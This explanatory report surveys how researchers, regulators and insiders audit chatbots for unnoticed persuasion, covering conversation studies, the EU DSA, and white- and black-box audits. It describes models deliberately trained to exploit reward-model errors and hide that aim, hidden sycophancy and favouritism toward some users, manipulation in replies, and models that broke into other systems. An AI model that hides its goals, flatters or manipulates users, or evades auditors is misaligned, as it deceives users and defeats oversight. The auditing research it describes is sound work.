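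The difference comes partly from how the researchers detected each harm. They often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and users who regret what they did are unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up. They identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a pleased user would make. The ratings therefore don't prove that distorted beliefs are always harder to notice than distorted actions. The researchers might not have counted someone as harmed if that person sent a cruel message and was still proud of it.

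The study also can't show what would have happened if Claude had replied differently. A user who liked being told that her colleagues were plotting against her might have preferred a reply that questioned this carefully and sympathetically. Ratings apply to whole conversations, so she may have given the thumbs up for something else Claude said. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

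Sharma and colleagues then tested one way users' preferences could affect later models. AI companies often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people would choose, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated many replies to each and used a standard preference model to pick the best. This selection did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The result is less worrying than the user ratings might suggest, but the preference model also did little to discourage such replies.

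In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not explain this. New Claude models came out around then, but people may also have begun to confide in Claude more, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The researchers had to use rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time. An outsider who gets permission to study a harm from two years ago may find that the company has deleted the relevant conversations.

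### A company that studies itself

Anthropic has an interest in results that make Claude look safe. Since this study made Claude look worse in several ways, there is little reason to suspect that it softened the findings. The greater risk is that companies publish only some of their studies, which outsiders can't detect from the published ones.

A more specific weakness is that one Claude model judged the conversations of others. If Claude models tend to misclassify a certain kind of flattery as kindness, the judge might miss it. The researchers found that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of people's. But "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so this result doesn't show how accurate the rates of severe distortion are. The first step also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

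The judge couldn't verify whether a partner Claude called manipulative really was manipulative. It also assessed each conversation separately, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

A small commercial or political slant would be even harder to find this way. Anthropic's rating guide covers biased information, but a judge who reads one chat about fuel tax can't tell that the model's answers slightly favour the tax across millions of other chats.

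The researchers have published their prompts and rating guides, so other companies could repeat the analysis. Outsiders could use them too, but only on conversations they already have.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress and attachment

OpenAI has published less detailed data on more people. Besides its estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, the company said in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups may overlap. With 800 million weekly users, each group has about 1.2 million people.

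Of these figures, the one for attachment comes closest to measuring a harm that users wouldn't report, since a person who loves a chatbot has little reason to complain. But attachment isn't always harmful, and outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI's software distinguished it from ordinary friendliness. They also couldn't read the conversations or measure the software's error rate.

OpenAI counted 0.07 percent of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, its mistakes could account for 0.05 percentage points, or most of that figure. The software could also miss people who express themselves indirectly, which would make the figures too low. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

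OpenAI's estimates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. A regulator could require both companies to report the same measures.

OpenAI's broader study of how people use ChatGPT, also from 2025, involved more than a million conversations. De Vynck notes in *ChatGPT’s most searched* that the company released it without peer review. According to United Nations University, no human read the messages. AI models classified them after software had removed personal information. The researchers also used a "data clean room", a secure system that ran approved queries only on groups of at least 100 users.

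### Asking users for their own copies

Outsiders can get conversations directly from users rather than from the companies, a method called data donation. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT and Claude let users download their chat histories. A researcher can ask volunteers to request their data, remove anything they want to keep private and send her the rest. Or she can give them a program that analyses the data on their own computers, so that she receives only the results.

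The Stanford researchers recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. Another team could invite ordinary users, most of whom would be satisfied, to collect conversations that nobody had thought to complain about. It could also ask for their views on fuel tax in January and June, then check who had discussed the tax with a chatbot in between. Companies don't usually have survey answers to match with their logs.

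Collecting donated chat histories works much better for studying common influences than rare ones. Suppose 1,000 people donate their histories, and OpenAI is right that 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. There would be about an even chance that none of the donors showed these signs that week. People in the middle of a delusion may also be less willing than others to give their chats to a university, and some donors may delete the conversations that matter most.

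### European law and the question of what ChatGPT is

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) could give researchers access that doesn't depend on volunteers. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers two kinds of access, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain.

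Researchers, including those at nonprofit groups, can obtain data that is already public on a service. This helps them study posts on a social network, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. To obtain private data, a person must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A journalist who doesn't belong to a research institution therefore doesn't qualify.

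The applicant must also show that her project concerns a "systemic risk". The law's list includes harm to elections, consumer protection and mental well-being, so research on political slant, hidden advertising or delusions could qualify. A national regulator has 80 working days (about four months) to decide whether to send the company a formal request, or longer if it gives reasons. The company can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data, but it can't automatically refuse on commercial grounds.

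On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. Ireland's media regulator will help to supervise the additional duties that come with designation, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. Those duties start to apply in January 2027, so by late 2026 no researcher had yet been able to use Article 40 of the DSA to obtain ChatGPT's private data.

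It is also unclear whether researchers can obtain ordinary conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT because it can search the web, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* says the law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when she talks to it about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that emotional dependency and manipulative design fell outside the law's strongest obligations. The Commission had not published the full text of its decision when the article appeared.

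A designated company must assess risks from its service and from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be a related system, which would bring the chats into the assessment. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) likewise treats ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the Commission's classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how it is implemented.

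Companies have interpreted their duties differently so far. Google's latest risk assessment includes unhealthy relationships with chatbots, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. X submitted three annual reports that did not assess Grok, although it had built Grok into its social network. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the law required X to include it. If OpenAI leaves ordinary chats out of its assessment, researchers may have to wait for the Commission or a court to decide whether the law allowed that.

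Even when the law clearly applies, researchers may have difficulty getting access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers involved in the process, says significant barriers remain. Tech Policy Press points out that the rules don't settle whether researchers can request information that a company has inferred about its users. For ChatGPT, that might include the labels OpenAI's software gives to people who seem distressed or attached. If a company says it can't supply something, researchers and regulators have little opportunity to check.

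The designation may help sooner with advertising. OpenAI plans to sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, and the law will require it to publish a searchable record of them. An auditor could use that record as Salvi and colleagues used their list of sponsored books, to check whether ChatGPT describes advertisers' products more favorably than their rivals'. The record wouldn't reveal an arrangement that OpenAI had failed to declare.

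### Orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

American researchers have no general right like the one in Article 40, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's owner. It asked how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm, especially to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement.

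These orders can reach companies that are too small for the European rules and can uncover tests that a company never published. But the answers go to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets and decides what to release. The public may also wait years for a report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. If a report on chatbots took as long, the chatbots it described would probably be out of use when it was published.

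Moore and colleagues propose a faster approach, in which companies would share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities. These records would cover harmful incidents as well as worrying patterns of use that nobody reported as harmful. The unreported patterns would be more useful for finding harms among satisfied users, but each company would still decide which patterns count as worrying.

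### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes, and usually expect nobody else to read the conversation. Removing names may not protect them, because a message about a dentist's divorce in a small town can still identify the dentist. Conversations can also contain other people's secrets, as when a woman donates chats about her sister, who hasn't consented to share them.

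This is a strong reason not to give even well-meaning outsiders large collections of transcripts, but a weaker reason to refuse them any access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that software can count behaviours across many conversations without researchers reading them. Outsiders could submit questions to the same systems and receive only totals. The European rules already allow a similar arrangement, in which researchers work on the data in a secure system without taking copies.

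Reporting only totals can hide rare harms and labeling errors. If a system reported only on groups of at least 100 users, a pattern that affected one user in 10,000 would remain hidden in any population smaller than a million. The Stanford researchers had to read the 133 messages flagged as violent to discover that 51 were flagged by mistake. An outsider who can't read any conversations has to trust the software's labels, even though doubts about those labels may be why she designed her study.

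A reasonable compromise would be to use software for the counting and let a few vetted researchers read a small random sample inside the secure system, with identifying details removed. Some users would still object to a stranger reading their conversations. The researchers could ask permission first, but users who are still happy with what the chatbot told them might see no reason to agree.

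## What auditors find with access to the model itself

Auditors who study the model instead of its users don't have to read anyone's private conversations. To test how much access to a model's weights and training data helps, researchers have hidden a behaviour in a model and asked people or software to find it.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

Companies often train a chatbot using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its replies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained a chatbot to exploit mistakes in this scoring. They first gave it invented documents describing dozens of supposed mistakes, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes, and it began to exploit the others too, apparently because it had learned a general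 aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal that aim. A user who got a recipe with an odd ingredient would have had little reason to suspect any of this.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not find the aim.

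This suggests that deeper access helps, but only four teams took part. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with black-box access. The successful teams also had a clue, because the training data included the invented documents. A real company's data might contain nothing so explicit.

### Which tools found which behaviours

A human team can play this game only once with each model, because afterwards the team knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

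The agent could always chat with the model and write its standing instructions. In most runs, the researchers gave it one extra tool.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
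| Prefilling, with a helper model | Writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts of test conversations, chosen for signs of trouble | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools, and they needed a helper model to write many varied prompts for the agent. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that looked inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. When that training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

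The agent never had the training data that the three successful teams in the four-team game could search, so these results don't necessarily contradict that game's. Most outsiders also can't use the best "black-box" tools, because ordinary chat apps don't let people write the start of a reply or make the model speak as the user. A reporter with a ChatGPT account is therefore closer to the agent that had no extra tool.

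The agent's success at detecting subtle persuasion varied by behaviour. Using chat alone, it reliably detected flattery and attempts to build an emotional bond, because both appeared in ordinary replies. But it identified a model that deferred to users when they were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 when it had Petri's transcripts. This behaviour appears only when the user makes a mistake, so an investigator whose questions contain no mistakes may never see it.

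Slanted answers on one political subject were even harder to detect. Some versions expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found this once by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose regulation-related features gave it an idea of what to ask about. Another version gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The tools that looked inside the model didn't help the agent find this, but user sampling did. The model wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. An auditor could use this method to look for a chatbot that manipulates only certain users, without first having to guess who they are.

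The success rates are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A newspaper that published nine false accusations alongside a true one would lose its readers' trust. Every model in the experiment had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours they deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. A more capable agent might use the tools better, since this one sometimes had the evidence but misread it, for example by mistaking growing enthusiasm for sycophancy.

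### Judging replies without knowing what to look for

An auditor who has only transcripts can't ask the model further questions. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise manipulation in existing replies. It described ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial, political and emotional manipulation, unjustified claims of expertise, and agreement that reinforces a user's beliefs. Despite the name, these behaviours can also arise by accident in training.

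The researchers had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, and told them to include one of the ten behaviours in half of the answers. They then asked ten larger models to judge the answers. In one test, they told the judges which behaviour to look for. In the other, they asked only whether the answer was manipulative.

| Judge | Told which behaviour: missed | Told which behaviour: false alarms | Not told: missed | Not told: false alarms |
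| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

When they weren't given a specific behaviour to look for, OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the supposedly harmless ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, because a reply could contain a kind of manipulation that the researchers had not planted, but the missed cases are harder to excuse. With a list of all ten definitions, o3 still missed a third.

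Srivastav and colleagues also tried the more recent GPT-5.4, which raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more of the manipulation. They consider their test easy because each behaviour was obvious and fitted into a single reply.

### Why most alarms are wrong when manipulation is rare

Half of the replies in that test were manipulative. In real use the share is probably far lower, and most alarms may then be false, as with the human grader in the earlier example. The chance that a flagged conversation really is manipulative, known as precision, is:

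precision = (s × p) / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, s is the share of those the detector catches (its sensitivity), and f is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector flags 95 percent of these but also 5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2 percent, are correct.

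The real detectors are worse than that imaginary one. With GPT-4.1's error rates when it did not know what to look for, about one alarm in 240 would be right. With o3's error rates, about one in 63 would be right, and o3 would also miss half of the cases. For half of its alarms to be right, the imaginary detector could flag no more than about one in 1,050 harmless conversations.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates but independent errors examined the 5,090 flagged conversations, about a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. But the same innocent remark will often mislead two AI judges, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

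An unreliable detector can still help an auditor compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose an update raises the share of manipulative conversations from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The imaginary detector would then flag 5.9 percent of conversations instead of 5.1 percent. The auditor would need about 12,400 conversations with each version to detect that change reliably, by the formula used for the fuel-tax survey. She couldn't tell which conversations were manipulative, and she would have to assume that the update hadn't changed the rate of false alarms, but she would have good reason to ask the company what it had changed.

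Access to the model would help an auditor investigate a suspicious conversation. She could rerun it without the company's standing instructions, or retell the user's story from the other person's side, and see whether the advice changed.

### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to more than a chatbot's replies. Nobody can try every possible message, so a black-box test can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. Auditors who see only the final reply also can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter the company added. If they ask the chatbot to explain an answer, its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

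"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends giving auditors two more kinds of access. With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's weights and internal activity and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is sycophantic, giving conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. By sending messages, she can only collect examples. With white-box access, she could train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics than examples alone could provide.

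In practice, a capable chatbot would rarely pass this test. A model that correctly interprets "I've voted Republican all my life" will almost certainly have some internal record of it, even if that record doesn't affect its tax advice, so the auditor would still have to find out whether and how the statement affects the model's answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for simpler audits and treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because a system's replies are direct evidence of how it behaves. Auditors can use the same method on any model, and it carries fewer of the risks that come with deeper access.

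The most serious of those risks is a leak. A stolen model could help criminals as well as competitors, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work without taking any material away. A company could let them run tests on its own servers, but it would need to check their requests, because some combinations of internal data would allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors to confidentiality. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

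On-site audits cost more, but access can also save money, because auditors retraining a model for a test could use settings the company spent weeks or months working out.

An auditor looking for commercial or political steering would probably find the company's documents more useful than the weights. An auditor with the weights but no list of sponsors or standing instructions would have to work much harder than Salvi and colleagues or the reporters who examined Grok.

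### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the companies with access like an employee's, after models from both had broken into other organisations' systems. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question those publicly.

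Customer data is off limits. METR could in principle examine whether Anthropic's training rewards flattery, but not how often Claude flatters real customers.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

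On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use inside the company. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

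Before the September pledge, METR had already begun using such access to review how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only a chat window could hardly have challenged the company on that point.

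Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. Most evidence about persuasion wouldn't help others develop AI faster, but a company might consider some of it commercially sensitive, such as its advertising contracts or its data on which replies keep people talking.

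### What the audit rules cover

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Auditors will check whether each company complies with duties that mostly concern "catastrophic risk", such as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A chatbot that moved two million people's opinions on a fuel tax, or encouraged thousands of family quarrels, would ordinarily fall outside that definition. State officials will receive the full audit reports, and the public will get redacted summaries.

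California has started by regulating the auditors. It will set up a public register during 2027, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit AI companies' compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the two new laws don't require companies to have audits, but a company that has one may be able to cite it in its defence if sued. The audits can cover more than catastrophes, but an auditor checking compliance with state law will look for subtle persuasion only if some other law restricts it.

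California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits could examine the emotional dependence that Common Sense Media's testers worried about. The law protects minors, so an adult who becomes dependent on a companion app would benefit only if the company changed the product for everyone.

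Of these regimes, only the European Union's names manipulation directly. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists "harmful manipulation" among four major risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also calls for outside evaluators to test these models, with some exceptions.

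A political campaign that used a chatbot to mislead millions of voters would fit that description well. It is less clear whether the code covers a chatbot that flatters people because they rate flattery highly, since nobody planned a strategy or chose a target.

The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects ordinary users, including adults, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm. Srivastav and colleagues doubt that current methods are good enough to enforce such a ban, because it depends on reliably detecting manipulation after it has happened.

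## Insiders and internal documents

A regulator who suspects manipulation has to work out afterwards what a chatbot did to its users, but some of the company's employees may have known at the time. Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often employees expose hidden wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers searched news coverage of each case to find whose actions first led to its exposure. After they excluded frauds that the companies had revealed themselves, 152 remained.

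Employees exposed 17 percent of these frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 percent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent.

Money seems to encourage employees to speak. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But employees who speak up also risk retaliation. They did not identify themselves in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who were named, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them,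 pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

These figures describe only frauds that came to light. To estimate how many did not, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Its clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, suddenly had new auditors and suspicious journalists examining their accounts. The researchers compared how often frauds that had begun before the scandal emerged at these companies and at others:

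share of frauds normally caught ≈ rate of exposure at other companies / rate of exposure at former Andersen clients

This method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. The best estimate was 33 percent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 percent. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share is likely lower.

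Fraud resembles unnoticed persuasion in that the victims don't know about it and the evidence is inside the company. But managers who commit fraud usually know the truth, and their records may contradict what they told investors. Short sellers can also profit from exposing the fraud. A chatbot's developer may not know that the chatbot is changing opinions, this may not be illegal, and nobody profits from finding out. Andersen's former clients also faced auditors who could recognise false accounts. Insiders and journalists therefore probably expose much less than a third of subtle persuasion, though nobody has measured the share.

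### What OpenAI's staff could see

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a chatbot company knew about such influence. The two reporters and their colleagues at *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

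The employees described how OpenAI chose the flattering update that it released and withdrew in April 2025. The company had A/B tested several candidate versions of GPT-4o by giving them to different groups of users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user.

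After users complained, OpenAI's engineers found that their training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company went back to a March version called GG, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had withdrawn an update, but few would have known that the replacement was also sycophantic, though less so.

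OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published within days, confirms that the company launched the update because users in the tests liked it, although some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off". It also states that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's explanation would have concluded that nobody at the company had identified the problem before the launch.

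Insiders also know what their company rewards. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. In October, after OpenAI introduced a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

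OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return because ChatGPT is useful. A 5 percent target is compatible with that, since a company can attract users by making a better product. The target still gives auditors a reason to check whether later versions became more flattering.

Employees can also connect complaints with changes to the product. Hill and OpenAI's executives were getting similar emails from people describing their discoveries. Hill could interview the people who wrote to her, but only OpenAI could check which version of ChatGPT each sender had used and whether other users had received similar replies.

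### Warnings that colleagues rejected

Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology for its companions. Others argued that adults should be free to use such companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

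A later warning came from OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In late 2024, they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean that heavy use harms people, or that unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

The research gave OpenAI's safety staff the idea of encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. OpenAI added the reminders months later, after reports of severe harm.

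Krueger's warning looks prescient partly because readers know what happened next. Employees of a large company make many predictions, and journalists have little reason to look for the wrong ones. The argument over breaks also looks more like a disagreement about weak evidence than a cover-up. The researchers had published their main findings in March 2025, so the public hadn't seen only the internal debate about what to do.

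Dyck and colleagues credited whoever began the exposure of a fraud, so for Enron they named *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually known as the whistleblower. By that standard, users and their families detected ChatGPT's effect on delusional users. Most of the employees who later spoke to *The New York Times* did not detect it but explained how it had happened.

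### Meta's written rules for chatbots

A leaked document can show that a company approved behaviour that might otherwise look like a malfunction. In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. Dawn's reprint of the Reuters report, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), describes rules that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules also let chatbots produce false information if the chatbots acknowledged that it was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

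Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were mistaken and contrary to company policy.

Other reporters had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers. Test accounts can reveal such behaviour, but not whether the company wanted it, tolerated it or had failed to prevent it. The rules partly answered that question, though they included a note that permitted replies were not necessarily ideal. They did not show how many children had such conversations. US Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the rules, a list of the products they covered, and the names of those who had approved them.

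Internal documents can also supply totals that outsiders lack. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes a report on Meta's estimate that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. A tester could easily have found scams on Facebook but could not have produced that estimate. Meta could because its staff had decided what counted as a likely scam and looked for examples. An employee could leak the number of people ChatGPT had talked into a false belief only if colleagues had already decided what counted as such a case and looked for examples.

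### The Facebook Files

The best-known leak of research on a product's users came from Facebook (now Meta). Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. The newspaper's series became known as the Facebook Files.

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described several years of research on Instagram. In 2021, Facebook's researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers with records of how long they used Instagram and what they saw there. Outside researchers would need the company's logs as well as a survey to do the same.

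The most quoted slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems. If 40 in every 100 girls had body-image problems, the slide would describe about 13 of the 100, not 33. Wells and colleagues had mentioned that the research was about girls with these problems, but a reader who saw only the slide's heading would not have known.

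Facebook also pointed out that the slide covered 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety. On 11 of them, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram made it better than made it worse. This is a fair objection to quoting the body-image result alone. However, all of these figures depend on girls' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, which could have been wrong in either direction. Facebook's researchers told the newspaper that the causes were unclear in some findings and that some studies had small samples.

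Facebook got better evidence about one possible cause from an experiment called Project Daisy. Teenagers had said that the "like" counts on their photos made them anxious, so the company hid the counts for some users. Those users' overall well-being did not measurably change. Executives still recommended giving everyone the option to hide likes, partly because parents and the press would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Outsiders might have mistaken the option for an effective remedy, although Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged at the launch that it had made little difference.

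The leak also showed what Facebook had withheld from two senators. A month before the article, they had asked for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of its own studies and said it kept the research confidential to encourage frank discussion.

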